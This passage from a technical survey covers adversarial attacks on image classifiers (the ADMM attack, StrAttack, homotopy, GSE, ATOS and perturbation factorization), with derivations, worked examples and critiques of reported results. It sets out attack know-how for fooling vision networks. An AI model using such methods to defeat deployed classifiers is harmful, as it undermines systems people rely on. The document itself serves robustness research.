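Zhao and colleagues point out that this rule keeps only changes of at least √(2/ρ). In the two-entry example with ρ = 50, that minimum is 0.2, and the iteration settles at (−0.216, 0), which changes one entry by slightly more than necessary. With ρ = 10, the minimum is 0.447. The dual variable then builds up over two iterations until the first entry passes the threshold, δ jumps far past the boundary, s falls, and δ returns to zero. δ ends up alternating between zero and about (−0.6, 0). A larger ρ avoids this cycle but keeps more small changes. Zhao and colleagues see the same trade-off on real networks, where a larger ρ raises both the success rate and the number of changed entries, so their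 ℓ0 attack searches over ρ. On MNIST, the search starts at ρ = 3, which keeps only changes above 0.82 of the full brightness range.

### The exact step for ℓ∞

For ℓ∞, Zhao and colleagues report that the x-step has no closed form and solve it approximately with 1,000 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They call the added computation negligible because none of these iterations runs the network. However, the step can also be solved exactly with little more than sorting.

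It comes from the Moreau decomposition, an identity that Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, use to turn the proximal step of any norm into a projection. Let B be the set of points whose dual norm is at most 1/ρ. Then

δ = v − (the nearest point of B to v).

The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, so for ℓ1 the set B is a cube. Projecting v onto the cube clips every entry to [−1/ρ, 1/ρ], and subtracting the clipped vector from v gives soft thresholding. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, so the ℓ∞ step subtracts from v its projection onto an ℓ1 ball of radius 1/ρ.

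That projection shrinks all the absolute values by a common amount t, stopping at zero, until they add up to 1/ρ. Subtracting it from v therefore cuts every change larger than t down to t and leaves the smaller ones alone. The level t satisfies

Σ max(|v_i| − t, 0) = 1/ρ.

If the absolute values of v add up to less than 1/ρ, the whole of v lies in the ball and δ is zero.

For example, let v = (0.36, −0.40, 0.04) and ρ = 20, so that 1/ρ = 0.05. If only the largest change exceeded t, then t would be 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, but 0.36 is also above that. With two changes above t, t = (0.40 + 0.36 − 0.05)/2 = 0.355, which lies between the second and third absolute values and is therefore correct. The four x-steps give the following results for the same v:

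| Size minimised | Rule for ρ = 20 | δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, squared | multiply by 20/22 | (0.327, −0.364, 0.036) |
| ℓ1 | shorten by 0.05 | (0.31, −0.35, 0) |
| ℓ0 | cancel if below 0.316 | (0.36, −0.40, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | cut down to 0.355 | (0.355, −0.355, 0.04) |

Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already published an exact projection in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, with expected running time proportional to the number of entries. Linehan (2024) agrees that the ℓ∞ step has no closed form but notes that algorithms based on the Moreau decomposition compute it in linear expected time. Matyasko and Chau (2021) build an ℓ∞ attack around this exact step in *PDPGD*.

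*ADMM Attack* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the ADMM attack, also replaces Adam here. It finds the level t by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains t. But the printed derivation requires only δ_i ≤ t and omits the matching limit on negative changes. For the v above, its formula gives (0.31, −0.40, 0.04), which shrinks the first change but not the largest one. This is worse than leaving v as it was. Applying the formula to absolute values and then restoring the signs corrects the error. The paper's ℓ∞ results are good enough that its code may well have done this.

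### The step that runs the network

Only the z-step has to deal with the network. With the original g, it searches for the image closest to x + s in ℓ2 distance that the network labels t. This is the smallest-perturbation problem again, but always in ℓ2 and with x + s in place of the original image. ADMM thus replaces an ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack with a sequence of ℓ2 attacks, each centred on the current x + s, with simple formulas for the updates between them.

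Since g jumps from 0 to infinity, a gradient method has no slope to follow. Zhao and colleagues replace g with c times Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss and solve the z-step with Adam. If ADMM starts from the original image with s = 0, the first z-step is exactly Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 problem, with 2c/ρ as the weight on the loss.

The weights c and ρ therefore depend on each other. In the linear example with ρ = 20, the first z-step reaches the boundary only if c is at least 1.2. Once s has converged, a c of 0.12 is enough. If c is fixed between these values, the first z-step falls short of the boundary, but the shortfall is carried into s and later iterations correct it. If c is below 0.12, the iterations never reach the boundary. For ℓ2, Zhao and colleagues fix ρ and search in every z-step for the smallest c that gives the target label. For ℓ0 they fix c and search over ρ, and for ℓ1 and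 ℓ∞ they fix both.

Matyasko and Chau criticise Carlini and Wagner's attack and EAD for restarting the optimisation for every new weight. Their own method updates the perturbation and the weight together. The criticism also applies to the ℓ2 version of the ADMM attack, which repeats the search over weights inside each iteration.

To keep z in the box, Zhao and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's substitution, z = ½(tanh(w) + 1), and use Adam to search over w. The substitution is still common. For example, *Heterogeneous Distributed Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization with Communication Compression* (2026) uses a version of it to compute one perturbation for several digit images. It works less well near the ends of the range because the slope of z with respect to w is 2z(1 − z), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 at z = 0.01. No finite w gives exactly 0, the value of most background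 pixels in a digit image. These pixels change slowly however large the network's gradient is for them.

*ADMM Attack* removes the substitution by adding a third copy of the image. One copy is used to keep the perturbation small, one to fool the network, and one to satisfy the box constraint. Each of the two constraints that make the copies agree has its own dual variable. The box step clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The network step still uses Adam, with two quadratic terms that keep its copy close to the other two. Until the copies agree, the copy that fools the network may have values outside the valid range, and the clipped copy may not fool the network.

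The x-step can also include the box. For ℓ1 and squared ℓ2, clipping the formula's result is enough, because each entry is a separate convex problem. For ℓ∞, clipping can give the wrong answer. Let v = (−0.3, −0.2) and 1/ρ = 0.3, so the x-step gives (−0.1, −0.1). If the box allows the first entry to fall by only 0.05, clipping produces (−0.05, −0.1). The exact solution is (−0.05, −0.05), because the second entry would otherwise set the largest change alone. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) states that the proximal step of a sum is neither the sum of the separate steps nor one applied after the other. It derives a combined step for ℓ∞ and a constraint, for attacks on networks that label every pixel.

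### The 2018 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the four attacks on two small convolutional networks, with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and on Inception v3, a pre-trained ImageNet classifier. For each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, they used 1,000 images from each of the smaller datasets and nine targets per image, for 9,000 attacks per dataset. They used only 100 ImageNet images, also with nine targets each. They tested the ℓ0 attack on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

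The table gives average perturbation sizes. The ℓ∞ rival is the iterated fast gradient method with ten steps.

| Size and rival attack | Dataset | Random target: ADMM | Random target: rival | Hardest target: ADMM | Hardest target: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 1.873 | 2.002 | 2.445 | 2.598 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.337 | 0.347 | 0.476 | 0.481 |
| | ImageNet | 0.568 | 0.681 | 0.701 | 0.866 |
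| ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| ℓ1, EAD | MNIST | 10.6 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| | ImageNet | 92.7 | 165.5 | 142.1 | 290 |
| ℓ∞, fast gradient | MNIST | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.218 | 0.378 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.0114 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| | ImageNet | 0.0059 | 0.0128 | 0.0092 | 0.0253 |

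ADMM produces the smaller perturbation in every row. The reduction ranges from 1% for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 with the hardest target to 64% for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their attacks are the strongest so far and succeed 100% of the time.

For ℓ2 on ImageNet with the hardest target, ADMM succeeded on 97% of the photographs and Carlini and Wagner's attack on all of them. The average sizes include only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on difficult images can look better. For example, the one-step fast gradient attack under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 has an average size of 48 for random targets, where it succeeds 47% of the time, but only 34 for the hardest targets, where it succeeds 1% of the time. ADMM's three failures can't explain much of its advantage over Carlini and Wagner's attack. Those photographs would have to need perturbations of about 6.2 on average, seven times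 Carlini and Wagner's average, to raise ADMM's average from 0.701 to their 0.866.

The ℓ2 gains are harder to interpret. Both attacks minimise the perturbation's ℓ2 norm with the same loss, so they have the same optimum, and ADMM's smaller perturbations mean that Carlini and Wagner's attack stopped short of it. Splitting may have helped by restarting the search from new centres, and so may extra computation. Each of the ten ADMM iterations tries nine values of c with 1,000 steps per value, which allows up to 90,000 gradient steps per target. The tables in the two ADMM papers don't give running times, and neither paper compares the two attacks at an equal number of steps.

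EAD does worse than ADMM in the ℓ1 rows partly because its objective also contains a squared ℓ2 term. On digits with random targets, ADMM's perturbations have a smaller ℓ1 size than EAD's but a larger ℓ2 size, 2.72 against 2.08. The largest change to any one pixel averages 0.99 for ADMM, nearly the whole range from black to white, and 0.77 for EAD.

The ℓ∞ comparison is the weakest. It includes only the one-step and ten-step fast gradient methods, although Carlini and Wagner had published an ℓ∞ attack and PGD already existed. Each of the ten steps has length ε/10, so a pixel that takes one step in the wrong direction can no longer reach the edge of the budget. A 64% reduction against this baseline is little evidence of how the method compares with stronger attacks.

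*ADMM Attack* repeated most of the experiments and found smaller gaps on ImageNet. For random targets under ℓ2, the averages were 0.555 for ADMM and 0.621 for Carlini and Wagner, a difference of 11%, down from 17% in the first paper. For the hardest targets, ADMM succeeded on every photograph and averaged 0.704, against 0.810 for Carlini and Wagner. Under ℓ1, the hardest-target averages were 127 for ADMM and 185 for EAD, so ADMM's advantage fell from 51% to 31%. EAD's average had dropped by more than a third since the first paper, and ADMM's by about a tenth. Variation between samples of 100 photographs may explain some of this, but the first paper probably also ran EAD with poorer settings. *ADMM Attack* claims a reduction of about 33% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its numbers give 18% for CIFAR-10.

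Some of these perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. With the easiest target, the second paper's ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet has an average size of 0.00268, but the smallest change an 8-bit pixel can store is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the figures must describe images before rounding. Rounding would also matter for the first paper's ℓ2 attack on ImageNet with random targets, where the average change per colour value is about a sixth of a brightness level.

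Zhao and colleagues also attacked defended networks. All four ADMM attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, at every setting they tried. Distillation multiplies the logits by a roughly constant factor and preserves their order, so attacks that compare logits still work. In a second test, they retrained the digit network with 9,000 adversarial images. The ℓ2 attack still succeeded every time but needed larger perturbations, and images from ADMM gave slightly more protection than images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. This is a mild form of adversarial training, because the added images are fixed. Mądry and colleagues instead use PGD to compute new ones as the network changes.

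Transfer depended on the confidence setting κ. Digits that barely fooled an undefended network rarely fooled a distilled one. At κ = 50, nearly 98% of digits with random targets transferred. At higher κ the rate fell because the attack increasingly failed on the undefended network. For κ above 40, ADMM's images transferred more often than Carlini and Wagner's for random and hardest targets.

All these comparisons date from 2018 and early 2019, before FAB, ALMA and SuperDeepFool, so the claim to be the strongest attack holds only against the other attacks in the table.

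## Perturbations confined to a few regions

None of the four measures of size depends on where the changes are. If four entries each change by 0.1, the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes are the same whether the four are neighbours or lie in opposite corners of the image. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) adds a term to the objective that favours changes to neighbouring entries. Its method, StrAttack, aims for group sparsity, with changes confined to a few predefined blocks of entries. StrAttack uses ADMM, and several of its authors also worked on Zhao and colleagues' attacks.

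### A penalty on groups of pixels

A square mask, r pixels on each side, slides over the image in steps of S pixels. The entries under the mask at each position, across all colour channels, form a group. If S equals r, the groups tile the image without overlapping. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues use 2 × 2 tiles, which gives 256 groups of 12 entries. On 299 × 299 ImageNet images, they use 13 × 13 tiles, which gives 529 groups of 507 entries.

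Let δ_G be the part of the perturbation in group G. The attack is targeted and solves

minimise f(x0 + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ·Σ‖δ_G‖₂

subject to the box constraint and |δ_i| ≤ ε for every entry,

where f is a constant c times Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss, and the sum runs over all groups. Without the group term and the limit ε, this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 problem.

The group term sums the unsquared ℓ2 norms of the groups. For the four changes of 0.1, it equals 0.2 if all four lie in one group and 0.4 if each lies in a different group. Squared norms would add up to 0.04 in both cases, so the grouping would have no effect. The unsquared norm also has a kink where a whole group is zero, which can keep the group at exactly zero, as the kink in the ℓ1 norm does for a single entry. Away from the hard limits, a group can stay at zero only if the gradient of f over its entries has an ℓ2 norm of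 at most τ, so a larger τ tends to leave fewer groups changed.

### Why Adam and FISTA struggle

Carlini and Wagner solve their problem with Adam, which follows the gradient of the whole objective. The group norm has no gradient at zero, where most groups should end up, and Adam's steps almost never land on exactly zero. An attacker using Adam with this norm would get many tiny changes instead of unchanged groups.

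FISTA, the accelerated gradient method used in the elastic-net attack, handles such kinks with a proximal step. Here the step would have to handle the group norms and both limits at once, and, as with ℓ∞ and the box, applying the separate formulas in turn does not give the exact solution. For example, suppose a group of two entries has the values (−0.3, −0.4) and the group norm alone would shrink it by half, to (−0.15, −0.2). If the first entry can fall by only 0.05, clipping gives (−0.05, −0.2), but the exact solution is about (−0.05, −0.16), because clipping one entry reduces the group's norm and the penalty then shrinks the other entry more.

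When the groups don't overlap, the combined step can be computed, although Xu and colleagues call this impossible. Each group is then a separate problem that can be solved by searching over one number, the group's final norm. When groups overlap, each group's problem depends on its neighbours, so this method no longer works.

### Three copies of the perturbation

StrAttack gives each difficult term a copy of its own. The network sees z, and the copies δ, w and y each have to agree with z. Each copy has a scaled dual variable, s_δ, s_w or s_y, which sums its past differences from z. One iteration updates the copies as follows:

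| Copy | What it handles | Update |
|---|---|---|
| δ | squared ℓ2 size | δ = ρ(z − s_δ)/(ρ + 2γ) |
| w | box constraint and limit ε | clip each entry of z − s_w to between max(−x0, −ε) and min(1 − x0, ε) |
| y | group norms | y_G = max(0, 1 − τ/(ρ‖v_G‖₂))·v_G, where v = z − s_y |

The three updates are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the method still alternates between two blocks of variables, the copies and z. The δ copy is optional for the squared ℓ2 size, which is smooth, because the z-step could handle that term directly.

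The y-step is group soft thresholding, which reduces the norm of each group by τ/ρ and sets any group with a smaller norm to zero. For example, let τ/ρ be 0.2 and let v have the groups (0.50, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.15). The first group has a norm of 0.50 and shrinks to (0.30, 0.03). The second has a norm of 0.18 and becomes zero. The 0.05 entry stays nonzero because the other entry in its group is large, even though the larger 0.15 entry is removed.

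Xu and colleagues suggest ρ = 1 and τ = 2, so the y-step sets every group with a norm below 2 to zero. Their CIFAR-10 perturbations have an average norm of only about 0.35 over the whole image, so every group is set to zero at first. While a group of y is zero, the dual variable adds z to v at every iteration. The group becomes nonzero once this running sum has a norm above 2, so the groups that the loss pushes hardest and most consistently become nonzero first.

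### One gradient per iteration

The z-step has to minimise f plus three quadratic terms that keep z close to

a′ = δ + s_δ, b′ = w + s_w and c′ = y + s_y.

Zhao and colleagues solve the corresponding step with up to 9,000 steps of Adam per ADMM iteration in their ℓ2 attack. Xu and colleagues replace f with its linear approximation at the current z and add (η/2)‖z_new − z‖₂², which keeps the new point close enough for the approximation to hold. The result is a quadratic problem with the solution

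z_new = (ηz + ρ(a′ + b′ + c′) − ∇f(x0 + z)) / (η + 3ρ).

This takes one gradient evaluation. (The paper's formula omits the primes and so, as written, would use the copies' targets from before the update, but the appendix includes the primes in the version for overlapping groups.) With the suggested η = 5 and ρ = 1, the old z has a weight of 5/8 and the other three points have 1/8 each, and z also moves against the gradient by an eighth of the gradient's length. The weight η grows with the square root of the iteration number, so later steps are shorter.

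The formula saves computation in each iteration but does not guarantee that z has the target label. If κ is 0, the gradient of the hinge loss is zero as soon as the network gives z the target label, and the quadratic terms then tend to pull z back towards a smaller perturbation until z loses that label. The iterates can therefore hover around the decision boundary, so an attacker has to keep the best one that the network mislabels.

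### Overlapping groups and their memory

If the mask moves by less than its own width, the groups share pixels and the y-step no longer separates. Xu and colleagues then create one copy of the perturbation per group and apply the group norm only to that group's entries in its copy. Each y-step again has a simple formula, but memory use grows with the number of groups. On CIFAR-10 they use a 3 × 3 mask that moves by two pixels, which gives about 225 groups. A 13 × 13 mask moving by six pixels over an ImageNet photograph would give 2,304 groups, and the copies alone would take about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

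Most of this storage is unnecessary. Outside its own group, a copy can take any value, and under the updates its only effect there is to pull z towards its previous value. This slows the search, since the z-step on CIFAR-10 at first divides the gradient by about 232 instead of 8. An implementation could solve the same problem by storing only each group's own entries, which on CIFAR-10 would take a little over two numbers per entry on average instead of 225.

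Overlapping groups can also be counted in more than one way. Suppose the changes fill a 3 × 3 block, and each group is one position of a 3 × 3 mask that moves one pixel at a time. One group covers the block, but 25 overlap it, and the sum of group norms penalises all 25. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) instead defines the group ℓ0 size as the smallest number of groups that cover every change, which is one in this example, and searches over a binary variable for each group.

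### Refining a fixed pattern

Once StrAttack has found which entries to change, a second run improves the sizes of the changes. It fixes every entry of δ whose absolute value is at most σ at zero, then minimises f + γ‖δ‖₂² over the rest under the same limits. The rule printed in the paper compares δ_i rather than |δ_i| with σ, which would set every negative entry to zero.

Without the group norms, the squared size and the limits can share one copy, because each entry is a separate problem that clipping solves exactly. The z-step becomes (ηz + ρa′ − ∇f)/(η + ρ) for the entries that may change. The same refinement can start from a pattern found by any other attack.

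Xu and colleagues set σ to remove the smallest 3% of the non-zero changes. The refined attack, which re-optimises the perturbation without them, succeeded for 73% of the perturbations. The other 27% failed even after re-optimising, so a sparse pattern leaves little room for further removals once the attack has converged.

### What StrAttack measured

Xu and colleagues used the same types of network and the same numbers of images and targets as Zhao and colleagues did in their ℓ2 tests. The table gives averages for random targets, for which every listed attack had a 100% success rate.

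| Dataset | Attack | Changed entries | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| | StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| | StrAttack, overlapping | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.508 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| | StrAttack, overlapping | 562 | 7.1 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
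| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed a sixth as many entries as Carlini and Wagner's attack, at nearly the same ℓ2 size. With overlapping groups, StrAttack's ℓ2 size was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose solver again stopped short of its optimum. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed a fifth as many entries, but its ℓ2 size was 56% larger and its largest change was two and a half times as large.

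The ImageNet perturbations also cover more of the image than "a few regions" suggests. The changed entries make up a fifth of the photograph, enough to fill about 103 of the 529 tiles. The share is 5% for the easiest target and 30% for the hardest.

Comparing StrAttack with an ℓ2 attack favours StrAttack, because minimising the ℓ2 norm does not encourage leaving any entry unchanged. Xu and colleagues cut each of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 perturbations down to its largest changes, keeping as many as StrAttack makes, and report that only 6.7% still worked. But cutting a dense perturbation without re-optimising it is a weak way to make it sparse. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a similar CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack had an average ℓ0 size of about 20. StrAttack's advantage over ℓ0 attacks is that its individual changes are smaller, which a comparison with an ℓ2 attack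 does not measure.

StrAttack's ImageNet images also reached the target label more often when Xu and colleagues transferred them to six other networks. The target was among the top five labels 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 15% to 25% for images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. StrAttack's perturbations had a larger ℓ2 size, which may explain part of the difference.

A separate test used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Xu and colleagues ran 5,000 untargeted attacks under the same ℓ∞ budgets and counted the share that worked:

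| Attack | Success at ε = 0.2 | Success at ε = 0.3 | Success at ε = 0.4 | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated fast gradient | 2% | 9% | 94% | 654 |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ | 2% | 10% | 96% | 723 |
| StrAttack, refined | 2% | 10% | 99% | 279 |

StrAttack did no better than the dense attacks within the budget the network was trained for, and all three almost always succeeded just beyond it. But StrAttack needed to change only 36% of the image's 784 pixels, so the other attacks were changing many pixels that contributed little.

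### What the interpretability score shows

Xu and colleagues argue that grouped perturbations are easier to interpret because they fall on the parts of an image that matter to the classifier. To test this, they mark the important pixels with a mask B and compute

‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂,

where B ∘ δ keeps the changes inside the marked area and sets the others to zero. The score is 1 if every change lies inside the marked area and 0 if none does. One version of the mask comes from an adversarial saliency map, which ranks pixels by how much a change raises the target's logit and lowers the original label's. Another comes from a class activation map, which highlights the regions that count most towards a given label.

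StrAttack's perturbations lie more in the regions highlighted by class activation maps than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the average score was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Squaring these scores gives the share of the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm inside the highlighted regions, which is 59% for StrAttack and 42% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With saliency maps the gap was smaller, and Xu and colleagues concede that it does not look significant.

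The score measures only where the changes are, not whether a person can tell from the perturbation why the label changed or whether changing the highlighted region caused the misclassification. It also depends on how much of the image the mask covers. A perturbation spread evenly over a photograph would score 0.65 if the mask covered 42% of it, so Carlini and Wagner's figure need not reflect any preference for important regions. The comparison also includes no ungrouped sparse attack, so it can't separate the effect of grouping from that of changing fewer pixels.

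### Successors without ADMM

Xu and colleagues needed ADMM because their objective had several terms that no single step could handle. Later attacks use terms that are easier to combine.

The homotopy attack, from Zhu, Chen and Wang, counts the changed groups instead of adding their norms. Counting is not convex, but it does combine with the limits. Let s_G be the values that a plain gradient step gives a group, and let a_G be the nearest allowed values. The solution is then

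δ_G = a_G if ‖s_G‖₂² − ‖s_G − a_G‖₂² > 2λ/L, and δ_G = 0 otherwise.

This is their hard-thresholding rule for single entries, summed over the group. The penalty for changing a group is a fixed λ, however large the change, so it does not shrink the group's entries, and clipping them is exact. This formula lets Zhu, Chen and Wang use an accelerated proximal gradient method related to FISTA. The method extrapolates from the last two points. On a non-convex loss, an extrapolation can easily fail to lower the objective enough, so a monitor rejects those that do.

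A second approach treats the perturbation as a matrix and limits its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm is a substitute for rank, as ℓ1 is for the number of changed entries. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* and the later *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) use the Frank–Wolfe method, which solves a linear problem at each iteration. Under a nuclear-norm limit, the solution to that problem is a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of the same pattern. After a few iterations, the perturbation is a combination of a few such matrices, so its rank is low. The 2021 paper presents this low rank as the attack's main difference from earlier ones.

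A low-rank perturbation can still cover the whole image, so *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) also uses weighted group norms to localise the perturbation. If the limit applies to the sum of the groups' nuclear norms, the solution to each linear problem puts the whole perturbation in one group, the region where the gradient has the largest singular value, so the perturbation spreads to at most one new region per iteration.

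*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) does not use predefined groups. Its attack first penalises the sum of √|δ_i|, which is closer than ℓ1 to a count of nonzero changes and still has a formula for its proximal step. With a weight of 0.01, the step sets a change of 0.06 to zero, reduces 0.07 to about 0.047 and leaves 0.5 almost unchanged at 0.493. Each pixel has its own weight. After every iteration, the attack blurs the map of changed pixels, lowers the weight wherever the blurred map is nonzero and raises it elsewhere, so that changes spread from pixels already in use to their neighbours.

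After a set number of iterations, GSE keeps only the pixels whose weight has fallen. It then minimises the loss plus a multiple of the ℓ2 norm over those pixels alone, using Nesterov's accelerated gradient method and setting all other entries to zero after each step. Sadiku and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase is a heuristic. The second phase resembles StrAttack's refinement on a fixed pattern.

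ATOS, from Heshmati and colleagues, avoids proximal steps. It applies the smoothed count to overlapping windows of 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 16 × 16 on ImageNet, so every term is smooth or has a usable gradient, and only the box constraint needs clipping. The smoothed count is convex while σ is large compared with the largest change. ATOS starts with σ near that size and, in its basic form, halves it after each stage of 200 gradient steps. Ten stages take 2,000 gradient evaluations. If the attack fails, ATOS restarts with more weight on the loss. At the end, it rounds the image to 256 brightness levels, which turns the many near-zero changes into exact zeros.

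### Head-to-head results

Each new attack's developers ran the comparisons with StrAttack themselves. The table gives success rates, the average amount changed and, where available, the average time per image.

| Run by | Test | StrAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Chen and Wang | CIFAR-10, average over targets | 100%, 546 entries, 143 s | Homotopy: 100%, 165 entries, 23 s |
| | ImageNet, average over targets | 100%, 55,410 entries, 2,243 s | Homotopy: 100%, 2,706 entries, 517 s |
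| Sadiku and colleagues | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 118 pixels | GSE: 100%, 42 pixels |
| | ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted | 100%, 7,265 pixels | GSE: 100%, 1,629 pixels |
| | ImageNet (ResNet-50), average over targets | 100%, 15,071 pixels | GSE: 100%, 12,014 pixels |
| Heshmati and colleagues | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 170 pixels, 0.16 s | ATOS: 100%, 101 pixels, 0.13 s |
| | ImageNet (vision transformer), untargeted | 100%, 6,111 pixels, 4.9 s | ATOS: 100%, 1,249 pixels, 5.7 s |
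| | ImageNet (vision transformer), least likely label | 100%, 17,672 pixels, 4.9 s | ATOS: 100%, 3,829 pixels, 10.1 s |

StrAttack still succeeds every time in these tests, and all three new attacks change fewer pixels or entries, though the size of the reduction varies by comparison.

The homotopy results in the table come from the version that counts single entries, whereas StrAttack minimises groups. When Zhu, Chen and Wang switched their attack to groups, it changed 502 entries on CIFAR-10, hardly fewer than StrAttack's 546, and its perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 0.88, against 0.50 for StrAttack. The changes were, however, concentrated in an average of 5.5 of 80 groups. On ImageNet the group version was still clearly sparser than StrAttack, changing 7,711 entries in 8.7 of 423 groups, but its ℓ2 size was three times as large.

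Sadiku and colleagues tuned GSE to minimise the number of changed pixels plus the number of separate clusters, but ran StrAttack with the settings its paper recommends for other networks, which favours GSE. GSE's advantage on CIFAR-10 is large enough to survive some retuning of StrAttack, and its perturbations there also had a smaller ℓ2 size (0.80 against 1.02). Its 20% lead in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 is less likely to survive.

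The Frank–Wolfe attack did worst in Sadiku and colleagues' tests. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 94.6% of images without a target, but ResNet-50 on only 47.4%, and on 7.3% with an average target. But they fixed its nuclear-norm budget at 5 for both datasets, so it failed on every image that needed a larger perturbation, while the other attacks could enlarge theirs. Its low success rate on large photographs therefore partly reflects the chosen budget.

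Results for the two newest attacks, GSE and ATOS, are mixed. In Heshmati and colleagues' own tests without a penalty on the largest change, ATOS changed fewer pixels than GSE in three of six settings and more in the other three. ATOS always succeeded, and GSE succeeded 98.4% to 100% of the time. ATOS's changes also fell in fewer 8 × 8 windows throughout. But in several places the table lists the same number of windows as changed pixels. A compact patch of changed pixels touches more windows than it has pixels, so some of these figures are probably copying errors.

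Reported success rates for the homotopy attack vary widely. Zhu, Chen and Wang report 100% for its group version, as do Sadiku and colleagues on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Heshmati and colleagues report 63% for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and 51% for attacks targeting the least likely label. All three groups used small CIFAR-10 networks, so the variation probably comes more from the settings than from the algorithm.

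Reported run times vary even more. A targeted StrAttack perturbation on CIFAR-10 took 143 seconds in Zhu, Chen and Wang's tests and about 0.17 seconds in Heshmati and colleagues', a factor of more than 800. Zhu, Chen and Wang attribute the long run time to repeating the whole algorithm to search for good weights, while Heshmati and colleagues process images in batches, which lowers the time per image. The homotopy attack took 23 seconds in its own paper but 754 in Sadiku and colleagues' group-wise tests, where GSE took four. Only comparisons within one paper are useful for judging speed. In such comparisons, ATOS is slightly faster than StrAttack on CIFAR-10 and slower on the vision transformer.

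## Choosing which entries to change with binary masks

Many sparse attacks control the number of changed entries only indirectly, through a penalty weight or ρ. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker fix this number in advance. The method separates which entries to change from how much to change them. Choosing the entries is then an integer problem, which the method solves with a form of ADMM designed for binary variables.

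### A magnitude and a mask

Fan and colleagues write each entry of the perturbation as a product,

δ_i = r_i·v_i,

where the magnitude r_i can be any number and the mask v_i is 0 or 1. For a target label t, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + λ·J_t(x0 + δ)

subject to: every v_i is 0 or 1, and Σv_i = k.

Here J_t is the cross-entropy loss for the target. The budget k counts colour values, so changing all three channels of one pixel uses three of the k.

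The 2018 ADMM attack puts the ℓ0 count in the objective rather than fixing it at k. Fan and colleagues object that this makes the count hard to set exactly and does not limit the size of individual changes, so the changes may be visible. Fixing k lets their objective minimise the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. The weight λ still needs tuning, and their attack tries up to six values per target.

### Why relaxing and rounding fails

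Letting each v_i take any value between 0 and 1, the usual first step in solving such a problem, removes the sparsity requirement here. Only the product r_i·v_i affects the objective, so any dense perturbation is feasible if every v_i is k/n and every r_i is n/k times the desired change. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries and k = 539, every mask value would be 0.175 and every magnitude 5.7 times the actual change. The usual next step is to round the relaxed solution, but this mask rounds to zero everywhere, and its values don't show which entries matter because they are all equal.

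Fixing the magnitudes makes the relaxation meaningful, but rounding the relaxed mask can still select more than k entries. Suppose k = 2 and three entries have equal magnitudes and equal effects on the loss. The relaxed optimum is (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), because spreading the budget evenly minimises the squared size, and rounding then selects all three entries.

The ℓ1 relaxation has a similar problem. According to *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021), an ℓ1 penalty on δ leaves many small changes, and rounding them away will probably undo the attack. The paper's method also factorises the perturbation, but puts the ℓ1 penalty on the mask.

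### A box and a sphere

Wu and Ghanem (2016), in *ℓp-Box ADMM*, replace the binary constraint with two continuous ones that have exactly the same solutions. A vector v with n entries is binary if and only if it lies in the box [0, 1]^n and on the sphere

‖v − ½‖₂² = n/4,

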